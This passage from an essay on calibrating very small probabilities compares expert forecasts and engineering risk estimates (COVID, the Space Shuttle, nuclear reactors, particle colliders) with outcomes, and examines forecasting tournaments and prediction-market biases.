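The experts' best guesses were also closer than the laypeople's. The official count of UK deaths was 75,346. The median forecast was 30,000 among experts, 25,000 among the most numerate laypeople and 20,000 among all laypeople. The groups differed more on infections, which the researchers later estimated at 6.4 million. The median forecast was 4 million among experts, 800,000 among the most numerate laypeople and 250,000 among all laypeople.

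Numeracy closed only about a seventh of the gap in interval coverage between the public and the experts. Since most of the experts also worked with numbers, and none took the numeracy test, the study can't fully separate the effect of numeracy from that of expertise. But it does show that numeracy was a poor substitute for knowing about epidemics or statistics. This goes against a strong version of the learnability account, which predicts that experts will do no better than anyone else at a new kind of event. The virus was new, but experts had models of how infections spread and data from earlier outbreaks. Social scientists' forecasts of the pandemic's social effects, for which such models are scarcer, weren't much better than laypeople's, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*.

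The study has a few weaknesses. The researchers recruited the experts through social media, and the experts made quick guesses, so government advisers might have done better. The correct answers to the four questions aren't independent, because the researchers calculated the number of infections from the deaths and an estimated death rate. All four questions also concern one pandemic, which turned out worse than most people expected, so someone who tended to give high numbers would have looked accurate.

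Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak erred in the opposite direction. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven forecasts that described a best case, four still predicted more deaths than occurred. So a simple rule, such as doubling experts' estimates, won't reliably correct them for the next outbreak. The experts' ranges were too narrow in both epidemics, and widening them would have helped whether the estimates were too high or too low.

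Experts who are overconfident about the near future sometimes give wide enough ranges for a more distant one. In mid-March 2020, 18 American specialists in modeling infectious diseases forecast the number of reported US cases less than two weeks later. Their combined 80% interval ran from 10,500 to 81,500, and the true figure was 139,061. Their interval for US deaths by the end of the year ran from 195,000 to 1.2 million, which included the true figure of about 380,000.

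A moderate error in the width of an expert's intervals implies a much larger error in her very small probabilities. Suppose her uncertainty follows a normal curve, and her 75% intervals contain the truth about 46% of the time, as the British experts' did. Her curve is then too narrow by a factor of about 1.9. An extreme outcome that she gives a 0.1% chance would really have a chance of about 5%, and one that she gives 1% would have about 11%. Real errors needn't follow a normal curve, and one pandemic is too little evidence to establish the factor of 1.9. But an expert who is only somewhat overconfident about the likely number of deaths could still underestimate the chance of an extreme death toll by a factor of 50.

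## Calculated risks compared with what happened

For machines, experts usually calculate very small probabilities from the failure rates of the parts instead of judging them directly, a method engineers call probabilistic risk assessment. Some accidents that they calculated to be very unlikely have since happened, and a few technologies have run long enough for a rough comparison between the calculated risks and what happened.

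### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

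The managers based their figure on little calculation. NASA argued in a 1985 document that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA's range safety officer had instead counted earlier rocket flights and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so its risk from them would be twice that of a single booster.

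Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that two outside analyses from the early 1980s had also reached very different answers. The J. H. Wiggins Company relied on engineering judgment, while R. K. Weatherwax made more use of failure data. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of 1 loss in 67.5 flights. For each estimate, the last column of the table gives the chance of at least two losses if that estimate had been right for every flight.

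| Estimate | Basis | Risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Belief that crewed flights must be reliable | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 120 |
| NASA engineers | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | Failure data | 1 in 35 | 90% |

The flight record rules out the managers' estimate and is strong evidence against Wiggins's. The two remaining estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 35, are both at least 1%, and the record can't show which was closer. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant risk per flight between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. The engineers may have been influenced by hindsight, since Feynman interviewed people after the accident. Weatherwax did not have hindsight, so his estimate is the best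 evidence here that experts could have got the risk about right in advance.

NASA's officials also misread their own flight record. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. In one case the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He took the erosion as evidence that nobody fully understood the joint, so the damage could be much worse on the next flight.

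NASA later built a detailed model of the Shuttle's risks. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report a risk of loss of 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They note that this agrees well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. But the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, so the agreement is not a successful forecast. The six remaining flights were too few to test the estimate.

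Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the same model to estimate the risk at different points in the program, which gives a rough idea of what the earlier calculations missed. The estimated risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, then dropped after each accident, by almost a factor of ten in all. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. They calculate that just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, which is what later destroyed Columbia, but they had underestimated how likely these failures were. The hindsight figures may be somewhat too high, because if the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance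 of losing none of them would have been only 12%.

### Nuclear reactors

Experts were estimating the risk of reactor accidents before there was much experience with reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll about an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. The experts put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The US Atomic Energy Commission, which cited the poll, admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. In 1966 the manufacturer General Electric also arrived at 1 in a million, by assuming that three major safety systems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplying the three probabilities.

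The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, led the three-year project, which used fault trees to trace how a meltdown could happen. According to a history by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the study's summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. The NRC set up an outside review in 1977. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that the NRC afterwards announced that it did not regard the study's figures for overall risk as reliable.

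The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Whether that was too low depends on which accidents count. The table compares four ways of counting them. Its figures come from Raju, a shorter 2014 version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues, and *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). The last column gives the chance of at least that many accidents if the estimate was right and all accidents were independent.

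| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if 1 in 20,000 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| All with significant melting of fuel, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors separate | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |

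The last row overstates the evidence, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The six accidents in the row above include two at early French reactors and one at an East German plant, while the study covered American reactors. The American record is the fairest comparison, and it is compatible with the study's estimate. But it contains only one accident, so it is also compatible with a risk several times higher.

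Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to any use of worldwide averages. Using an average means assuming that reactors are interchangeable and have not changed over time, but calculated risks differ by more than a factor of ten even among American plants, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. This is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the plant's own calculated risk is right, and no single plant will run long enough to test it. The NRC's staff concede that analysts should reexamine their methods when calculated and observed rates differ greatly.

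In the 2014 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real risk in 1975 was four to ten times what the study calculated. The higher figure comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They argue that the study was about right for the dangers it covered. Poor instruments in the control room turned the fault at Three Mile Island into a meltdown, and operators at Chernobyl took actions that no risk analysis had considered. Only Fukushima then counts as a known kind of risk, which gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years. This defense is weaker than it looks, because the study's calculation didn't cover tsunamis either. Siu and colleagues point out that it gave no figures for earthquakes and other external events, or for fires and floods inside the plant.

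Later studies added many of the missing routes. Analysts began to model fires in detail after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or running at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power. American plant studies from the mid-1990s that included such hazards imply an average of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. More recent estimates for 61 American reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 and average 1 in 20,000. That average matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, since the newer studies cover more hazards and the plants have improved. Part of the fall since the 1990s comes from changes in the models rather than from safer reactors.

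Manufacturers calculate much lower risks for new designs. Raju lists 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for the French EPR, 1 in 2 million for the American AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for a Russian reactor in India. Assuming that all reactors share one constant accident rate, Raju finds that the past record leaves less than a 1 in 10²³ chance that this rate is as low as 1 in 10 million. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because the accidents happened in older reactors for which nobody was claiming such a low risk. Raju also let safety improve exponentially over time and still could not reconcile the record with the calculations. The record is a good reason to distrust a method that has left out major causes of accidents before, but it is weak evidence of how safe the new designs are. Showing directly that a reactor's risk is below 1 in 2 million would take about 6 million reactor-years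 without an accident, roughly 400 times the experience the industry had gained by 2012.

### Failures with a shared cause

When a system has more backups, ignoring a shared cause of failure can make the calculated risk wrong by far more than the factor of ten in the earlier pump example. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

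Rating agencies had a similar problem with mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. The safest claims would lose money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, and the agencies gave many of these claims their highest rating.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the safest claim on the pool loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting if they fall and a 3.7% chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the safest claim now has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing money. An analyst who estimated the risk of every loan correctly but assumed that defaults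 were independent would underestimate the risk of the claim by a factor of more than two million.

House prices then fell across much of the United States, and the agencies downgraded many of the securities they had given top ratings. This case is a less exact test of calibration than the Shuttle or reactors, because a rating is a grade, not a stated probability, and some downgraded securities still paid investors in full.

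### Famous failures and forgotten successes

People remember these cases because something went wrong. Suppose engineers correctly calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for each of 1,000 machines. There is a 63% chance that at least one will fail, and journalists and official inquiries will examine the one that does. Anyone who knew only about that machine would conclude that the engineers had been badly wrong.

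Selection can't explain why the estimate by NASA's managers fits the Shuttle's record so poorly. If their figure had been right, only about one in a million Shuttle programs would have lost two or more vehicles, and there has been only one Shuttle program. But selection could explain the 4% result for the three famous reactor accidents, because someone who checked 25 well-calibrated estimates for different technologies would expect to find about one result that looked as bad.

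Several estimates that get less attention were roughly right or too high. NRC studies compared the failure rates that analysts had assumed for reactor components with later operating data and found them generally consistent. For whole safety systems, calculated and observed reliability agreed reasonably well in four of the five types tested, and there was too little data on the fifth. Where the early studies relied on expert judgment to estimate how often initial problems would occur, such as a fault that forces a reactor to shut down, the estimates were higher than the rates in the operating data. So the experts' errors did not all make reactors look safer. Their estimates were better for parts, which fail often enough to provide feedback, than for meltdowns.

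Feynman reports that engineers at the manufacturer of the Shuttle's main engines put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000 per mission, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA never lost a Shuttle to a main engine failure. If the risk of such a loss had been 2 in 100 per mission, the chance of 135 flights without one would have been 6.5%. The consultant's higher figure was therefore probably too pessimistic, unless most engine failures would have left the Shuttle intact. 135 flights are too few to show which of the other estimates was most accurate.

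Including every case of a given kind avoids selecting only famous failures. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first and second flights of new rockets by experienced developers from 1980 to 2017. Of 151 launches, 15 failed. They say that new rockets have failed much more often than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature rocket whose early design faults engineers have already found and fixed. For a hypothetical new rocket, they estimate that the risk of failure falls from about 1 in 7 on the first flight to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. They don't list what each rocket's developers had predicted, so their data can't show how far off each prediction was.

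Benjamin and colleagues came closest to a systematic comparison, combining data on rockets, reactors, aircraft and military equipment. Across 19 rocket systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The size of the gap depended on the design. The Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed hurriedly, started with about ten times the risk from known causes. The American Delta started with hardly any excess risk because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risks analysts miss or underrate are commonly four or five times as large as those they fully understand, which would make the total five or six times the calculated risk.

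They suggest adding a margin to calculated risks, from nothing for a system that has flown at least 125 times to nine times the calculated figure for a new design that engineers developed in a rush. This is a sensible correction for rockets, but the evidence for it is uneven. Most of the rocket programs had no risk assessment, so the researchers inferred the known risk from later failure rates. They also chose programs with enough accidents to study, which probably makes the margins too large for technology in general. Most of the data come from systems that failed at least once in a few hundred uses, so there is no reason to think that multiplying a calculated risk of 1 in a billion by five will be enough.

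### When the argument itself may be wrong

For risks that small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the number it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out why. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. The probability that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens anyway is just under 1 in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe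 did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

The second term hardly affects larger estimates, such as when it adds 1 in a million to a risk of 10%. The correction can also lower an estimate, as it would if there were a flaw in an argument that something is almost certain. But it would probably raise an estimate of 1 in a billion, because practically any other value is higher.

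Ord and colleagues cite evidence that serious flaws are more common than 1 in 1,000. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give patients the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

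Physicists can also leave something important out of a model. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody knew that radioactivity was heating it.

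These examples show that careful people make mistakes, but they don't give a flaw rate for safety reports. Most of the errors in the journals were slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely overturn a conclusion, and a safety report gets more checking than a typical paper. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, and a report with dozens of steps has more places for an error than a drug chart. A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is plausible for a long and novel argument, but it is a judgment.

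### The collider risk assessments

Ord and colleagues apply their argument to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. In one influential analysis, this evidence was used to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

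That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. If the chance of disaster, given a mistake, was above about 1 in 1.5 million, the possibility of a mistake would add more than 2 in a billion to the risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have been around to observe anything else. When they corrected for this, they calculated that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues see the episode as a warning because experts had relied on the argument for years without noticing the flaw. But the corrected calculation still showed that the risk was small, and its upper limit was lower than the original one. The episode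 is evidence that P(not A), the probability that a safety argument is flawed, is not tiny. It is also weaker evidence that the danger may remain small even when an argument fails.

Some people feared that the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, might create a black hole. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that established physics implies such a black hole would evaporate at once. They added that cosmic rays should already have produced similar black holes. If these didn't evaporate, those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived, and neutral ones able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

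Ord and colleagues thought this case was much stronger than a single argument, but not strong enough to settle the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the project. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and called for further analysis by a group that included non-physicists.

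The collider has since run without causing a catastrophe, as we would expect whether the risk was 1 in 10 million or 1 in a trillion.

The weak point in Ord and colleagues' argument is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. They admit this number is the hardest to estimate, yet the total risk depends almost entirely on it. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a 10% chance of catastrophe given a flaw makes the total risk 1 in 10,000, while a 1 in a million chance makes it 2 in a billion. A physicist could reasonably say that if the safety argument failed, she would return to what she believed before reading it, and that she had never thought a collider was likely to destroy the Earth. Both that belief and the 0.15% figure are guesses.

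Ord and colleagues reply that further arguments can shrink the part of the risk that depends on this guess. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when the arguments are flawed is 1 in 1,000, adding the second argument reduces this part of the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team look for mistakes.

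The benefit of a second argument depends on how independent it is of the first, as with a pump and its backup. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also ruin the second, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the original report.

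## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Nobody can test the parts of a coup or a border war the way engineers test a pump, so governments mostly rely on people's judgment about such events. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament to find out how good that judgment could get. Five research groups recruited forecasters and sent in daily probabilities on the same questions. After two years Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

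### The Good Judgment Project

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the project's first three years, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and did not select them for knowledge of the topics. About a quarter had doctorates. Those who stayed for a whole year earned $150 to $250, plus $100 if they returned the next year. Some spent more than ten hours a week on their forecasts.

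One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011, and another was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. The project calculated a Brier score for each day's forecast and ranked people on leaderboards, so the volunteers had the regular feedback that experts on catastrophes lack.

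Moore and colleagues measured calibration using the outcome each forecaster thought most likely. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of that outcome and were right 63.3% of the time, an overconfidence of 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%). The gap was 4.3 points among people who worked alone without training and 0.7 points among trained teams. It averaged 12 points in Tetlock's earlier study of pundits and advisers. The volunteers' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were.

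At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. They generally stayed ahead of the others the next year, whereas most top performers in a game of luck would fall back. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) report average Brier scores of 0.093 for superforecasters, 0.153 for all forecasters and 0.189 for untrained people working alone. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the program's average scores over four years were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

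This is strong evidence that some people can forecast politics with both good discrimination and good calibration. But IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it aimed for events with a chance of between 10% and 90% and rejected the rest as too easy. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow. A government that wants a very small probability is asking this kind of question, which the tournament deliberately excluded.

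### Forecasts close to 0% and 100%

Forecasters often gave extreme answers, especially as deadlines approached. In the data that Moore and colleagues analyzed, which exclude superforecasters, people said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in 84% of those. When they were 95% sure, they were right more often, 90% of the time. The certain forecasts were least accurate when made soon after a question opened.

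A forecaster who is certain of one answer to a yes-or-no question gives the other a 0% chance. So about one in six of the outcomes that these forecasters ruled out happened, close to the 15% for events that Tetlock's pundits called impossible or nearly impossible. As with the pundits, the rate would be far lower for rare events.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people to test whether precise numbers contain more information than rough ones. They divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, so every forecast up to 14% became about 7%. If the original numbers had been falsely precise, this rounding would not have reduced accuracy. For superforecasters' answers in the lowest range, it worsened the Brier score by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, it worsened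 the average by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Superforecasters' very low forecasts therefore contained information that rounding removed, while most people's meant little more than "unlikely".

The 86% is weaker evidence about very small probabilities than it looks. Suppose a superforecaster correctly gives an event a 0.1% chance. Her expected Brier score is about 0.001, and rounding her answer to 7% adds 0.005, making the score six times as bad. Saying 1% instead would have added only 0.00008, or 8%. Rounding worsens her score mainly because 7% is much too high for a question that is almost settled. A forecaster can avoid nearly all of that penalty without being able to tell 1% from 0.1%.

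Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with a logarithmic score, which could in principle have shown more. But 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and to avoid infinite penalties, they changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% before scoring. This removed the difference between forecasts of 0% and 1%.

A study of disease forecasts has a similar limit. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports calibration errors equivalent to a typical gap of 6.6 percentage points when the crowd's forecasts were sorted into groups 1 point wide, and 3.9 points when the groups were 5 points wide. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because the narrower groups contain fewer forecasts. The wider groups put all forecasts from 1% to 5% together, which is reasonable for outbreaks in the news but too coarse for a once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic.

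### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb is known for arguing that rare, extreme events matter more than all the ordinary ones together. In 2007 he praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments for showing how badly calibrated political experts were. In 2013 the two wrote a paper in which, according to Tetlock and colleagues, they recognized that their aims were complementary but failed to bring them together. By 2022 Taleb and his co-authors were calling the superforecasting program a "masquerade". They accused it of using sports-like tournaments to estimate the tails of distributions, for which they recommend extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series.

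A simple model of war shows why Taleb worries about tails. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance to a war that kills more than 1,000 people, and both are right. They disagree about how quickly larger wars become rarer. The first thinks that, once a war has passed 1,000 deaths, the chance that it kills more than x people is

(1,000/x)^0.5

The second forecaster thinks the exponent is 0.75. For 10 million deaths, the first forecaster's formula gives a probability of 1% and the second's 0.1%. A tournament would give both forecasters the same score on the yes-or-no question, even if one of them was wrong by a factor of ten about the wars that cause most war deaths.

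Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never set out to estimate such tails. IARPA wanted better answers to short-term questions with clear outcomes, and the program supplied them. They agree that forecasting extreme wars would require different methods, such as asking forecasters for a full distribution of death tolls and scoring it logarithmically. They concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer. Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the benefits disappear, and at the time of their reply, nobody had tested whether training and selection could produce teams that cope with tail risks. The XPT was partly an attempt to find out.

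Their own illustration of forecasting skill, which uses hypothetical curves based loosely on tournament results, shows how the benefit shrinks when events are rare. A superforecaster who catches half of the events that happen also raises false alarms for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecaster's warnings are correct, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If both keep the same skill when the events have a 1 in 1,000 chance, nearly all of their warnings are false. About 1 in 320 of the superforecaster's warnings is correct, roughly twice the ordinary forecaster's rate of about 1 in 620.

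A very cautious policymaker gains even less. On the same curves, catching 99% of events means false alarms for 90% of non-events with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters.

Tetlock and colleagues have a stronger case against Taleb's alternative. He favors precaution against systemic risks, those that could spread and bring down a whole system, whether or not anyone can quantify them. Yet he accepts that some claims of catastrophe are frivolous, and he limits his rule to a class of processes in which losses multiply. Somebody still has to decide which disaster scenarios are plausible enough to count. Counting all of them would let anyone with a frightening scenario veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider, but anyone who counts only some is making a rough judgment of probability without stating it.

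That is a good argument against pretending to do without probabilities, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. A regulator may need to know whether a risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, yet have nobody to ask whose record would justify believing the answer. Stating a number lets other people challenge it, but it can also give a guess more authority than it deserves, which is much of Taleb's objection.

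The two programs complement each other best when a disaster comes with some warning. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if early signs had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A forecaster with a good tournament record has shown she can judge probabilities of around 10%, so a 10% estimate from her deserves more trust than a 1% estimate. This helps only if the warning comes early enough to act on and the danger builds slowly enough for forecasters to revise their estimates.

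### A million forecasts

Prediction markets now cover many of the subjects that IARPA asked about. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* gives examples including whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday and whether a US bank will fail by the end of January. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so people usually read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance.

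In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues published in *PNAS* the largest test of these prices so far. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade with real money, Manifold, which uses play money, and Metaculus, where people state probabilities instead of trading. The questions span twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Overall, events with a p% forecast happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) praises this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

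An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that people can know the future sooner and more broadly than is often assumed. The published version, by Dickerson and colleagues, puts more stress on systematic errors in some very important areas. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, an article in Hebrew, that the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

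War and technology are the subjects closest to the catastrophes that worry governments, so it would help to know whether forecasts there are also too high below 1%. The paper's abstract gives no separate result for that range, so the errors about war could equally come from prices of 20% or 40%. Markets can also be well calibrated overall and still have large errors below 1%. If events priced at 0.5% happened 0.1% of the time, the price would be five times too high, but the difference of 0.4 percentage points would barely show on a chart running from 0% to 100%.

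Good calibration doesn't prove that traders know more than the base rate, as Decker points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026), so market prices need to be compared with a simple alternative, which they don't always beat. Dudley and Magdaleno note in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) that traders are self-selected and usually lack training in epidemiology, though they can react quickly to news.

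After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in early May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the price had dropped to 5%, after about $14 million of trading. Kalshi traders were then putting the chance of an international health emergency being declared over hantavirus at 7%. Such emergencies are considerably more common than pandemics, so the two prices are hard to reconcile unless the contracts' terms differed substantially. If the emergency price was about right, the pandemic price was probably several times too high.

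### The favorite–longshot bias

Gamblers on horse races tend to overpay for longshots, so those bets lose more money on average than bets on favorites. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. If prediction markets have the same bias, contracts that cost a few cents will pay out less often than their prices imply, so market prices will overstate small probabilities.

There is some evidence that prediction markets overstate small probabilities. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate the γ of the log-odds formula from the section on question wording. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month from their deadline, γ was 1.83, meaning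 prices were too close to 50%. With δ set to 1, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and 5 cents to about 0.5%.

The same formula would convert a price of 1 cent into a probability of roughly 1 in 4,500. But Le excluded prices below 5 cents, where the smallest possible change in price has a huge effect on the log-odds, so the study provides no evidence for applying the formula to such low prices.

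Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used records of 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what people would have gained or lost by buying contracts below 10 cents and holding them until the outcome. The result depends on how they averaged the purchases. In the table, the pricing error is the percentage of purchases that paid out minus the average price in cents, so a negative error means prices were too high.

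| Averaging method | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money pooled | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
| Each event counts equally | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points |

An "event" on Polymarket can contain many contracts. The 2024 presidential election, for example, had a separate contract for each candidate. If one event has a single cheap contract that returns 50%, and another has nine that each lose 20%, the average contract loses 13% while the average event gains 15%. In Polymarket's records, events with many contracts also tended to have worse returns. The pooled loss is larger still because most of the money spent on cheap contracts went to events where those contracts did badly.

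In the middle row, buyers lost money even though the contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied. These results can both be true because a pricing error of a given number of percentage points changes the percentage return more when the contract is cheaper. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying out, and another costs 8 cents and has a 9% chance. The first is too expensive by half a point and loses 50% on average. The second is too cheap by one point and gains 12.5%. Averaged across the two contracts, prices are too low by a quarter of a point, but the return is a loss of about 19%.

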